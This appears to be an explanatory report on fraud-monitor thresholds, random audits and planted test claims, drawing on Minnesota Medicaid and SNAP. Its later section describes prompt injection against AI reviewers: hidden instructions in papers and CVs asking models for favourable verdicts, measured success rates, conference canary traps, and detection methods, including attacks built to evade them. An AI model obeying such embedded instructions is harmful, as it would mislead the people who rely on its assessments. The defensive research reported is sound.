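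For this reason it often makes more sense to investigate a provider than a single claim. If $500,000 is at stake with one provider and a discreet inquiry costs $10,000, the threshold for investigating is only 2%. By mid-January, Optum had sent the state findings on a small number of providers that together covered 151,698 paid lines and $21.4 million.

The formula needs a probability, which most anomaly detectors don't supply. An isolation-forest score of 0.76 does not mean a 76% chance of manipulation. To convert scores into probabilities, a programme can fully investigate a random sample of claims in each score range. If 12 of 200 sampled claims with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 turn out to be manipulated, p for that group is about 6%. Staff have to repeat this from time to time, because the probability for a given score will change when the base rate or the attackers' methods change.

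### The ROC curve

Lowering a threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each possible threshold. A monitor that guesses produces a diagonal line, and a very good one produces a curve that climbs steeply before it bends to the right. The AUROC scores used earlier to compare detectors measure the area under this curve.

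The next table shows five points on one curve. The 2% row is the monitor from the earlier example, with 1,000,000 claims and a base rate of 0.5%. The other rows assume that the scores of honest and manipulated claims follow bell curves with the same spread. The last two columns show the net saving when each correct alarm saves $3,000.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarms | Precision | Net saving, false alarm costs $240 | Net saving, false alarm costs $2,240 |
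|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 95% | 54,500 | 9% | $2.4m | −$97.1m |
| 2% | 90% | 24,400 | 18% | $8.7m | −$31.1m |
| 0.6% | 79% | 9,900 | 40% | $10.5m | −$1.5m |
| 0.1% | 60% | 4,000 | 75% | $8.7m | $6.7m |
| 0.02% | 42% | 2,300 | 91% | $6.2m | $5.8m |

If false alarms only take up staff time, the best of these settings has a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. If they also harm claimants, the best setting has a rate of 0.1%, and the programme should accept missing 40% of the manipulation.

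The cost formula applies to the least suspicious claim flagged, while precision is an average over all flagged claims. At the 0.6% setting, 40% of alarms are right, but the least suspicious flagged claim has only about an 8% chance of being manipulated. That is close to the 7% threshold, so the setting is about right, and the 40% precision is not a reason to flag many more claims.

On the graph, the best point is where the slope of the curve equals

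(1 − b)C / (bL),

where b is the base rate. To the left of that point, the extra right alarms from a lower threshold are worth more than the extra false ones. To the right, they are worth less. In the example the slope should be about 16 with the lower cost and about 149 with the higher one. Rare manipulation and expensive false alarms both push the best setting toward the steep left-hand end.

The AUROC does not show this. The monitor in the table has an AUROC of 0.99, as high as the best result in the network-attack test described earlier, but a poorly chosen threshold could still make it lose $97 million. The AUROC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, including many that would produce more alarms than any agency could handle. A programme choosing between detectors should compare their detection rates at the false-alarm rates it could tolerate.

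### When staff numbers set the threshold

Most agencies can't check every claim the formula selects. They rank the claims, and staff work down the list until they run out of time, so the last claim they reach sets the threshold.

A team that could check 4,000 claims would end up at the 0.1% setting in the table, whatever a false alarm cost. If each false alarm cost $240, the team would be too small, because checking about 6,000 more claims would add $1.8 million to the net saving. If each cost $2,240, extra investigators who continued down the list would reduce the net saving.

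On 29 October 2026, Minnesota's inspector general had 3,167 open intakes, the first stage for a new allegation, and 1,761 open cases. The state has secured funding for more than 400 new anti-fraud posts over two years. If each of the 12,281 lines flagged in January took ten minutes to review, screening them would occupy 51 full-time employees for a week, about as long as DHS allows for that step. Staff can go faster by reviewing each provider's lines together.

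Once there is a backlog, a lower threshold may catch nothing extra for months. It makes the queue longer, and if payments stop while claims wait, honest claimants wait longer for their money. A false alarm therefore does more harm when there are many other alarms.

Attackers can exploit a limited staff. Someone who files thousands of crude false claims under invented names could fill the top of the list and push a smaller, more careful fraud below the point where investigators stop. Agencies can reduce this risk by grouping claims that appear to share an origin, so that each scheme takes up only one place on the list.

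Computer-security teams face the same shortage of reviewers and sometimes start by deciding how many false alarms to allow. *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) used earlier data to set a threshold that would allow 1,000 false alarms per million harmless events, the same rate as in the fourth row of the table. On one large set of network alerts, a fixed model with this threshold caught only 36% of the important ones. When the model was updated using the true status of a few thousand alerts, with the threshold unchanged, it caught 40% but raised 151% more false alarms.

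The overall improvement was small, but the set of detected cases changed substantially. The updated model gained 3,000 detections and lost about 2,300, or 40% of those the original had made. An agency that updates its monitor should therefore check which cases the new version no longer flags. If it looks only at the overall detection rate, it could miss a type of fraud that it used to catch.

### Several thresholds for one monitor

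A monitor needs only one threshold if the agency has only one way to respond. Most agencies have several, from a request for a document to a refusal to pay, and each has its own costs. The same formula applies to each step if L and C stand for the extra loss it prevents and the extra cost it imposes. These invented figures are for a $3,000 claim:

| Response | Extra loss prevented if manipulated | Extra cost if honest | Threshold |
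|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Request a document | $1,000 | $20 | 2% |
| Delay the payment | $1,000 | $250 | 20% |
| Investigate fully | $700 | $700 | 50% |
| Stop the payment | $300 | $2,700 | 90% |

A claim with a 10% chance of being manipulated would lead to a letter asking for a document, such as a payslip, and one with a 60% chance would lead to a delay and an investigation. If an honest claimant is much more likely than a cheat to produce a valid payslip, receiving one could lower the probability from 10% to below 2% without delaying the payment.

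Whether the agency should investigate before it delays a payment depends on the claimant. A delay would probably cost a large hospital $250. If it would cost a family $2,000, the threshold for delaying the family's payment would rise to 67%, assuming the other figures stayed the same. The agency should then investigate at 50% and delay the payment only if the evidence became stronger. Welfare-rights groups ask for something close to this, and it follows from the same formula that the officials could use.

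Minnesota's process has some of these steps. Minnesota DHS told providers in its *Prepayment Review November 2025 roundtable* (2025) that a flag could lead to a request for documents and a pause of up to 90 days. If staff saw signs of fraud, DHS would deny the claim and refer the provider for investigation. Optum's priority ratings reflect both the money involved and the strength of the pattern, much as the formula does. The December delay applied to every provider without any such grading, which amounts to a threshold of zero for one of the more harmful responses.

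Stopping payments to a provider can also hurt its clients, and this happens even when the alarm is right. If H is the harm to clients, the threshold becomes

p > (C + H) / (L + C).

With L at $100,000 and C at $40,000, the threshold is 29% if no client suffers. If stopping payment does $30,000 of harm to clients (H), the threshold is 50%. If H were greater than L, no amount of certainty would justify stopping payment without first arranging other care. Since November 2025, Minnesota's DHS has tried to reduce this harm by contacting county leaders before it stops payments to a residential provider, so that case managers can help residents move. DHS says that in recent cases the residents were mostly not receiving the services they needed anyway, which would make H small.

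### Facts and whose losses count

Some of the disagreement in Minnesota is about checkable facts. If DHS fully investigated 300 randomly chosen flagged claims and found 30 manipulated, it would know the precision was about 10%, give or take three or four percentage points. It could count policy breaches separately in the same sample. It could also measure how long honest providers waited, how many missed a payroll and how many clients went without a visit. CMS could settle part of its dispute with the state by sharing the evidence behind its list of high-risk providers.

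The answers wouldn't produce an agreed threshold, because people also differ about whose losses count. In the $3,000 example, three officials could agree on every fact about the monitor and still choose different thresholds. One who ignores the claimant's $2,000 loss would choose 7%, and one who counts it dollar for dollar would choose 43%. A third might count it double, reasoning that losing $2,000 hurts a family without savings more than it hurts millions of taxpayers, and would choose 59%.

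Supporters of close monitoring can argue for a larger L. DHS argues that money lost to fraud can't pay for care. On that view, L should include the harm to disabled people who go without help as a result, and the threshold should be lower.

Some objections don't fit into the formula. A person may believe that nobody should lose their income before seeing the evidence and having a chance to answer it, whatever the savings. That person could accept a 2% threshold for requesting a document and still reject a 99% threshold for stopping a payment without a hearing.

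## How to estimate the manipulation that was missed

The threshold calculations in the last section assumed that the programme knew its monitor's detection rate, but nobody can work this out from the alarms alone. A programme that investigated all 24,400 alarms in the running example would find that 4,500 were right, whether the monitor had missed 500 manipulated claims or 50,000. The detection rate would be 90% in the first case and 8% in the second.

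A supporter of closer monitoring can take a small number of confirmed cases as a sign that the monitor misses a lot, while a critic can take it as a sign that there is little to find.

### Auditing claims that raised no alarm

The most direct way to estimate how much manipulation was missed is to pick unflagged claims at random and check each one fully. An adaptive attacker can't avoid being picked by studying the monitor, because selection doesn't depend on anything in the claim. But a random audit finds few missed attacks because they are rare. The example has 500 of them among 975,600 unflagged claims, or about 1 in 1,950, so an audit of 2,000 claims would find about one on average.

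Each manipulated claim found in that audit represents about 488 in the whole group (975,600 / 2,000). Auditors would therefore estimate 488 missed attacks if they found one and 976 if they found two. About 36% of the time, they would find none.

Even if auditors find no manipulation in a random sample of claims, the monitor may have missed many attacks. If a share p of claims is manipulated, the chance that n random audits all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Auditors who find nothing in 2,000 claims can therefore be 95% confident only that the share is below 0.15%. The monitor could still have missed about 1,460 attacks and detected only 75% of the total. To show with the same confidence that it missed fewer than 100, auditors would have to check about 29,000 claims and find nothing.

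The next table shows what larger audits would achieve. The range is the 95% confidence interval if auditors find the expected number, and the cost is based on the earlier figure of $240 a check.

| Claims audited | Manipulated claims found, on average | Range for total missed attacks | Cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 1 | 12 to 2,700 | $0.5m |
| 10,000 | 5 | 160 to 1,140 | $2.4m |
| 30,000 | 15 | 270 to 800 | $7.2m |
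| 100,000 | 51 | 370 to 650 | $24m |

At $3,000 each, the 500 missed claims cost the programme $1.5 million, and counting them precisely would cost far more than that. A small audit is still worthwhile because it can reveal a much bigger problem. If the monitor had missed 50,000 claims, 2,000 audits would find about 100 of them.

Auditors can also learn more from the same number of audits by sampling some claims at a higher rate than others. On the ROC curve in the last section, loosening the threshold from a 2% to a 5% false-alarm rate raised the detection rate from 90% to 95%. About 250 of the 500 missed attacks are therefore among the 30,100 claims just below the threshold, and 2,000 audits there would find about 17 of them. To combine the groups into an unbiased estimate, auditors count each manipulated claim they find as 1/π claims, where π was its chance of selection. They still need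 to sample the other 945,500 claims, because a careful attacker would try to score well below the threshold.

All of this assumes that a full check is correct. If auditors overlook a fifth of the manipulated claims they examine, their estimate will be a fifth too low on average. Mistaking honest claims for manipulated ones is a worse problem when manipulation is rare. If auditors make that mistake with one honest claim in 1,000, a sample of 2,000 containing one manipulated claim will produce about two wrong findings for every right one.

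### Learning only from cases that somebody checked

Random checks also improve the monitor. A classifier learns from past cases with known outcomes, and most programmes have outcomes only for claims that investigators chose to check. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose a northern and a southern district each have 10,000 claims, and 1% of the claims in each are manipulated. Investigators check 1,000 claims in the north and find 10 manipulated ones, then check 100 in the south and find one. If the programme trains a model on all 20,000 claims and treats the unchecked ones as honest, manipulation will look ten times as common in the north as in the south. Investigators who follow the model's scores will then check more northern claims and find more cases there, so the next model's bias will seem to have even more evidence behind it.

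Training only on the 1,100 checked claims would fix this if investigators had picked them at random within each district. But investigators usually follow tips and suspicious patterns, so their cases may include no examples of other schemes. Testing the model on those cases wouldn't show whether it misses the other schemes. The Dutch government used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods, so its results could not show how much fraud there was elsewhere.

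A programme can limit the problem by reserving some of its checks, perhaps one in ten, for claims chosen at random. It can then use those claims to test each new model.

### How SNAP checks a random sample

America's main food-assistance programme, SNAP, has audited random cases for decades. State agencies decide who qualifies and for how much, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has historically paid the full cost of the benefits.

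Each month, every state draws a random sample of the households receiving SNAP benefits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and purpose* requires a large state to select at least 2,400 cases a year, or 1,020 if it agrees not to challenge the result over sample size. The state can't replace a selected household with a more convenient one. Reviewers read the case file, check income databases, interview the household and contact other people who can confirm its circumstances. States review about 50,000 cases a year, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, and federal staff review about half of them again.

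From these reviews, USDA estimates

payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) / total benefits.

The two kinds of error add up instead of cancelling out. Errors within a tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal 2024, are not counted, so a household overpaid by $50 counts as correct, while one overpaid by $60 adds the full $60 to the total. For fiscal 2025, USDA (2026) announced a national error rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion.

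USDA describes the errors as largely unintentional, such as a caseworker miscalculating expenses or a client forgetting to report a change in income, so the figure is not an estimate of fraud. Reviewers record a cause for each error, and some causes involve suspected deception. But the sample leaves out households already under investigation for deliberate violations, so counting the errors with those causes would still underestimate fraud.

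### When chance decides the bill

A 2025 law made the error rate much more important by requiring states with a rate of 6% or more to pay 5% of their benefit costs, rising to 10% at an error rate of 8% and 15% at 10%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026), the charges are due to start in October 2027, with a delay for states whose rates are 13.33% or higher, so a state just under that line would have been better off with a few more errors. Higham (2026), in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, reported that congressional negotiators had agreed on a bill to postpone the charges for all states until fiscal 2030, but Congress has yet to pass it.

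Sampling error could cost a state a lot of money under these rules. Suppose one household in ten gets $110 too much or too little on a $200 benefit, so the true error rate is 5.5%. With a sample of 1,020 cases, the standard error is about half a percentage point, and the estimate has about a one in six chance of exceeding 6%. If it does, a state that distributes $2 billion in benefits would owe $100 million. With 2,400 cases, the chance would fall to about one in 14. Real errors vary in size, which makes the estimate even less certain.

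The Congressional Research Service noted in October that USDA had not said how it would apply the charges, and it assumed that the estimate alone would decide them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* counts 11 states within half a percentage point of the threshold for a much higher charge.

The penalties also give states a stronger motive to interfere with the measurement, and state staff do the first round of reviews. USDA (2018) explains that the department published no error rates for fiscal 2015 and 2016 while it investigated the quality of the data in all 50 states. In 2017, Wisconsin and Virginia each paid about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased their reviews to report fewer errors.

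A state could also lower its rate without changing the reviews, because the rate covers only households that receive benefits. Reviewers check refusals in a separate sample, which doesn't affect the charge. A state that made people with complicated finances give up on applying might therefore look more accurate.

### Risk scores, AI flags or both

Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reported that states are trying to reduce their error rates by spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that look for mistakes before benefits go out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate what such systems might achieve.

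Chohlas-Wood took the errors that SNAP reviewers had found in fiscal 2024 and simulated three ways for staff to catch them before payment. In the first, a machine-learning model scores each case's risk of containing an error, and staff search the riskiest cases. In the second, a hypothetical language model reads each case file and flags specific discrepancies. The third combines both methods, with staff checking the flags in order of risk and then searching the unflagged cases.

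Most of the figures for how well the checks work are assumptions:

| | Risk scores | AI flags |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time per check | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance that staff correct an error they check | 50% | 80% |
| Share of detectable errors that get a flag | – | 80% |
| Share of flags that point to a real error | – | 80% |

Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above the 6% limit. Risk scores alone could bring 25 of them below it, AI flags alone could bring 19, and the two combined could bring 26. In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk scores alone and the combination worked, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combination.

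A good part of that gap comes from the study's assumptions. It assumes that in an hour a reviewer can check 12 flags, of which 9.6 are real errors, and correct about 7.7 of them. In the same hour, the reviewer could search six parts of case files chosen from the risk ranking, but would correct only three errors even if every part contained one. The flags therefore lead to more than twice as many corrections, however good the risk model is. Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, and the combination remained cheaper in most places. But the study didn't test a language model on real case files, and Chohlas-Wood calls it an open question whether one could find the errors reliably enough.

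The risk model was trained on randomly chosen cases, which is unusual and largely avoids the selective labels problem. But the public data leave out households that reviewers found completely ineligible, so the training data included no cases in which the right payment was zero.

The AI flags would miss most deliberate concealment. If someone has two jobs and reports only one, the application, the payslips and the caseworker's entries will all agree. Chohlas-Wood therefore assumes that the software can't detect income that an applicant never disclosed. If it could also detect unreported and withheld information, flags alone would bring all 27 jurisdictions below the limit, instead of 19. In the combined method, staff don't search a flagged case any further, so a flag for a harmless typing error could lead them to overlook a hidden job.

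SNAP's full re-check can find some hidden jobs, because reviewers use wage databases and talk to people outside the household. It probably still misses many jobs that pay cash. An audit-based estimate of concealed income is therefore likely to be too low, however many cases the auditors sample.

### What 78 claims can support

The federal government also relied on a sample when it decided in November to refuse Minnesota more than $112 million in Medicaid money. According to Minnesota DHS, CMS reviewed 330 claims from a quarter with more than 6 million claims for high-risk services. It rejected 78, worth about $112,000 in total, and extrapolated from those.

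A sample of 330 claims can be useful. If CMS chose them at random, about 24% of the claims it chose from had faults, give or take five percentage points. That margin would be almost the same whether it chose from 60,000 claims or 6 million.

However, the rate applies only to the group from which the sample came, and DHS does not know how CMS chose the claims. CMS evidently didn't draw a simple random sample from the whole quarter and scale it up. Scaling from 330 claims to six million would have multiplied the $112,000 by about 18,000, giving about $2 billion, but the actual multiplier was about 1,000. CMS may have sampled a smaller group, given some claims more weight or made some other adjustment.

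A smaller group would fit with the earlier history. The decision follows a $259 million funding freeze in February. In its letter explaining the freeze, CMS (2026) attributed about $80 million of it to providers it had selected by their billing history and its own data analytics. If the 330 claims came mainly from providers like these, the 24% is weak evidence about other providers.

The dollar total is less certain than the share of faulty claims, because a few expensive claims can make up most of it. Federal health auditors often demand only the lower end of the estimate's statistical range, so that chance errors favour whoever has to pay. DHS can't tell whether CMS made this kind of allowance unless it sees CMS's method.

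The kind of fault matters even more. DHS describes missing signatures, dates and addresses, and The Hill's *CMS blocks $112M in Medicaid funding to Minnesota* (2026) reported that the federal letter cites missing documents and mismatched dates. These faults may justify refusing payment but, like the policy breaches Optum found, they don't establish fraud. To estimate fraud from the same 330 claims, auditors would have to find out whether the patients received the services, for example by asking them.

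By contrast, CMS's regular random review of Minnesota found only 1.3% of the state's direct payments to providers improper in 2025, according to Georgetown CCF. Both figures could be right, since the regular review covers all such payments, measures dollars rather than claims, and may involve different providers. It doesn't measure fraud either. Nationally, 77% of the improper Medicaid payments in these reviews resulted from insufficient documentation.

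Minnesota has 60 days to appeal. MPR News reported that the state planned to ask CMS for more information first, and that the decision will become final if nobody challenges it.

### Planting false claims

A programme can also test its monitor with false claims of its own, as GAO did with 20 fictitious insurance applicants and researchers did with artificial collusion rings. Because the testers know which claims are false, they can measure the detection rate directly.

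This is much cheaper than a random audit. Suppose testers plant 100 false claims and the monitor flags 90. Its detection rate is then probably between 83% and 94%. If investigators have confirmed 4,500 right alarms on real claims, the number of missed attacks is

missed = confirmed × (1 − d) / d,

where d is the detection rate. With d at 90%, the answer is 500, and the range is roughly 260 to 950. A random audit would need about 20,000 claims to do as well.

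To keep the test realistic, staff who review the alarms shouldn't know which claims are planted, or they may take more care with them. The programme must recover any money it pays out, keep the fictitious claimants from taking places that real people need, and remove the planted claims from its training data. Ideally, the testers didn't design the monitor, since designers tend to test for the attacks they had in mind when they built it.

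Even independent testers can plant only attacks somebody has thought of. Suppose the programme also contains 2,000 manipulated claims from a scheme nobody has imagined, and the monitor catches none of them. The detection rate estimated from the planted claims would still be 90%, but the true rate would be 64%. A random audit of 2,000 unflagged claims would now find about five manipulated ones, with less than a 1% chance of finding none.

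## Whether language models help the attacker or the monitor more

A fixed formula such as Colombia's poverty index uses only specific answers from a form. A language model reads the whole document, and it receives both the document and its own instructions as text. A claimant can therefore add a sentence telling the model to approve the claim, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. A few years ago, hardly any tester would have thought to plant a claim like this. Every fact in it can be true, so a check on wages or addresses would find nothing wrong.

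Most of the measurements come from scientific publishing, where some reviewers and conferences use language models to assess papers. Places at a good conference are scarce, so authors have much the same motive as other claimants.

### Instructions hidden in papers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions in manuscripts on arXiv, a public website for research papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes 18 of these manuscripts. The hidden text was often white or microscopic, so people would overlook it, but software that extracts text would pass it to a language model. Some of the instructions only asked for a positive review, while others gave the model a detailed framework for its assessment.

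One excuse was that the instructions were traps for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. This is hard to believe, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors, and harmless instructions could have served just as well as traps. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes an author who had hidden such instructions and agreed in hindsight that harmless ones would have been less risky.

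Job applicants also hide prompts in their CVs. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) used web searches to collect 113 documents with hidden prompts, 65 of which were CVs. Nearly all the prompts in the CVs were instructions to recommend the candidate or something similar.

How well this works depends heavily on the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 conference papers with and without a short hidden instruction to be positive. The table shows five of the models on papers from ICLR 2025. The researchers treated a score of 8 out of 10 as good enough for acceptance.

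| Model | Papers scoring 8 or more without the instruction | Lower-scoring papers that the instruction raised to 8 or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% | 38% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 0.4% |

The two most easily manipulated models in the table also scored the most generously, so a hidden instruction had few low scores left to raise. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) similarly found that many models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers. An assessor that approves nearly everyone is useless for sharing out a scarce resource, even if nobody manipulates it.

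Results for the same model also vary with the task. GPT-4o-mini raised only 26% of the lower-scoring ICLR papers to 8 or more, but 94% of those from NeurIPS 2022. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an earlier test by several of the same researchers, found only a modest rise in scores and almost no change in what the reviews discussed. An agency therefore can't rely on somebody else's test of the model it uses. It also can't assume that a newer model is safer. OpenAI's newer models were much harder to manipulate than its 2024 one, but Gemini-3-Flash, released in December 2025, was still easy to manipulate.

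Authors can also raise an AI reviewer's scores without hiding instructions in their papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 sources on AI in scientific publishing. In one experiment it describes, researchers kept a paper's methods, data and results fixed and repeatedly rewrote the presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. Such rewriting is harder to police than a hidden instruction because there is no forbidden text to find and clearer writing is usually welcome.

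The rewriting worked because the researchers could query the reviewer repeatedly. OWASP recommends limiting how often each user can query a model, which slows this kind of trial and error. A benefits agency could also avoid showing claimants a new score each time they reword an application, though it would still have to explain its final decision.

### Conferences set traps of their own

Hidden text can also catch reviewers who use language models after agreeing not to. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, used it this way in 2026, as its organisers report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). ICML had one policy that banned language models in reviewing and another that allowed limited use. It applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine.

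The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's file for any language model to include both phrases in its review. They found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, that broke the ban, written by 506 reviewers. ICML requires authors to supply reviewers in return for considering their papers, and the organisers rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among those caught.

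The random choice of phrases was the main protection against false accusations. Suppose an honest review happens to contain ten phrases from the list. The chance that these include both of the phrases chosen for that paper is

(10 / 170,000) × (9 / 169,999),

or about 1 in 320 million. ICML had roughly 80,000 reviews, so even one such coincidence would be very unlikely. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged any review at all under the ban. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only commenting on it.

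ICML largely avoided the base-rate problem by planting a signal that honest reviewers would almost never produce. However, the calculation covers only coincidental matches. A match shows that a reviewer used a model, but it doesn't show that the review was bad or that the reviewer meant to deceive anyone.

The trap also missed an unknown number of violations. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in ICML's tests, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or edit the model's output, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have caught only the most careless offenders.

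NeurIPS tried something similar later in 2026, with less convincing safeguards. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the phrases included "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer might easily write. One reviewer found the same prompt in all four papers assigned to her. If NeurIPS reused its phrases this widely, it could not calculate the chance of a coincidence as ICML did, though it could check how often the phrases appeared in older reviews. The organisers declined to discuss the details because they said it would make the method less effective.

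The NeurIPS trap also caused a different kind of false alarm. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, converted a paper to another file format, saw the hidden text, and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put it there. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. Auer argues that such traps treat reviewers as suspects and damage trust. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers there strongly supported it.

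Agencies that pay outside experts to assess grant applications could use the same method. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), the research behind ICML's check, reports that a planted marker appeared in up to 89% of model-written reviews of proposals to the US National Science Foundation. Using the method on claimants would be harder to justify. Hidden text on a benefit form could confuse a blind applicant whose screen reader read it aloud, and many claimants are allowed to use AI.

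### Checks for hidden instructions

The simplest check compares the text that software extracts from a file with the text that a person can see. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first looks for passages that resemble known instructions. It then makes an image of that part of the page, reads the visible words from it and reports any suspicious words that don't appear in the image. Without the image check, the tool would flag Murray's own paper, which quotes many such instructions in visible text.

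Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025. It raised three alarms, all false, for a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. It found the hidden prompt in all 113 documents collected from the web, but Murray had found many of them by searching for phrases like those on the tool's list, so it might still miss an instruction in unfamiliar words. ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers that year, so either the papers' authors had removed them before publication or PhantomLint missed them.

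An agency can avoid much of this problem by giving the model an image of each page instead of the extracted text, so invisible words never reach it. A visible instruction in small print or inside a figure would still reach the model.

Another approach is to remove the suspicious passage and score the document again. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first asked one model to look for hidden instructions and score the paper in a single step. It detected 99 of 100 attacks, but 25 papers still scored more than 1.5 points too high and 17 scored more than 1.5 points too low, apparently because the model overcorrected. It worked better to find and delete the instruction in one step and score the cleaned paper in another. This method detected 97% of attacks, and three papers still scored too high and none scored too low.

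This approach doesn't require anyone to decide who is guilty. If the software deletes an innocent paragraph, the claimant loses only that paragraph of the application. Adaptive attackers are still a serious problem. When Zhou and colleagues had a model write instructions designed to avoid notice, the single-step version detected only 24% of them. They did not report the same test for the two-step version.

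Comparing several models' scores may help a monitor detect hidden instructions, because an instruction that changes one model's score may not change another's. The monitor would first need to correct for each model's usual level, because models also score honest papers differently. On the ICLR 2025 papers, Llama-3.3-70B's scores averaged 1.81 points above human reviewers' scores, and GPT-5.4's averaged 0.54 points below them. Without the correction, an alarm set to go off when the two models' scores differ by two points would flag the average honest paper.

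Some attacks also work on more than one model. Instructions that Zhou and colleagues developed against GPT-5 raised its scores by 2.2 points and those of a DeepSeek model by 2.7, so comparing the two models' scores would have revealed little. Instructions developed against DeepSeek raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15, so a comparison would probably have exposed them. Neither group of researchers measured how often such a comparison would raise false alarms.

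Software companies also offer classifiers trained to recognise injected instructions. *SafeReview* (2026) tested one, Llama Prompt Guard 2, against the strongest attacker built for the study. At the recommended threshold, it flagged 10.6% of honest papers and 11.9% of papers containing attacks. If 0.5% of all papers contained attacks, a flagged paper would have only about a 0.56% chance of containing one. Giving every flagged paper the lowest score made the overall ranking worse than using no defence.

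### Claims made by machine

A language model can also write the false claim. In 2023 the inspector general for the US Social Security Administration (SSA) warned that criminals would use AI to make fraud faster, more believable and more profitable (SSA OIG, *Letter to Acting Commissioner on AI*). Graham (2026), in *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*, quoted an official from the same office making a similar point in September. WMAR's *Government agency starting to see scammers use A.I. to steal benefits* reported that the office had begun to see chatbots used in attempted thefts, but this doesn't show how common they are.

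Measured fraud can differ greatly from predictions. In spring 2025, SSA added anti-fraud checks to claims made by phone. According to internal documents described in Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025), the checks found two probably fraudulent claims out of more than 110,000, and retirement claim processing slowed by 25%. The checks may have missed some fraud, and they weren't designed to measure the use of AI. Still, the results are a reason not to add a slow check based on a prediction alone.

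The evidence that models can produce convincing false documents is stronger. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents wrote papers about made-up experiments, and AI reviewers judged some of the papers favourably.

Language models may help attackers more by making false claims cheaper to prepare than by making them more convincing. Suppose a false claim pays $3,000 and takes $60 worth of work to prepare. Ignoring penalties, it is worth submitting if its chance of success is above 2%. If a language model cuts the cost to $3, any chance above 0.1% is enough. A monitor that stopped 99% of false claims would make the $60 claims unprofitable but not the $3 ones.

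More manipulated claims would also strain a monitor, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. In the running example of 1,000,000 claims, suppose AI raised the number of manipulated claims from 5,000 to 20,000, while the number of honest ones stayed at 995,000. Precision would rise from 18% to 47%, but missed attacks would rise from 500 to 2,000, and investigators would have 37,900 alarms to check instead of 24,400.

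Language models might make monitoring less effective, because a model can write a thousand different descriptions of losing a job, which would defeat a search for copied text. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which rewriting weakened the signals that plagiarism checks use but kept much of the original content. But varying the words doesn't give the attacker a thousand bank accounts or wage records. A programme that expects machine-written claims should therefore put more effort into finding shared accounts, phones and addresses. These links are weaker evidence where an attacker can easily invent identities, as GAO did with its fictitious insurance applicants.

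### Reading the whole file

Models could help monitors most by reading everything in a file. Staff with ten minutes for a case may not notice that a tenancy agreement on page 40 contradicts an address on page 3. A model can compare every page with every other and point to the two passages so that a person can check them quickly.

Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food-assistance errors had to assume how well a model would do this. The nearest real measurements, all of them on scientific papers and all described by Wang and colleagues, are mixed:

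- On a 2025 test with 91 known errors in published papers, no model found more than 21% of the errors, and at most 6% of any model's reports were right.
- In a 2026 study of 82 papers, expert scientists rated GPT-5.2's criticisms above the best human review on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, at 60% to 48%. Its individual criticisms were less often correct, though.
- Another 2026 study edited papers so that the evidence no longer supported key claims. The AI reviewers' scores changed no more than they did after cosmetic edits.

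The first result is probably out of date, since models have improved a lot since then. Finding two different addresses is also much easier than finding a mistake in a proof. But the third result is worrying for any agency that would ask a model for an overall score. Asking the model to list specific contradictions, with page numbers, seems safer.

An attacker can also use a language model to find and correct the contradictions in a false application before submitting it. Honest people's applications are often inconsistent, because people forget dates and employers make mistakes. A monitor that checks only for internal consistency may therefore rate a careful fraud above a true claim, which is the same weakness the electricity-grid monitors have.

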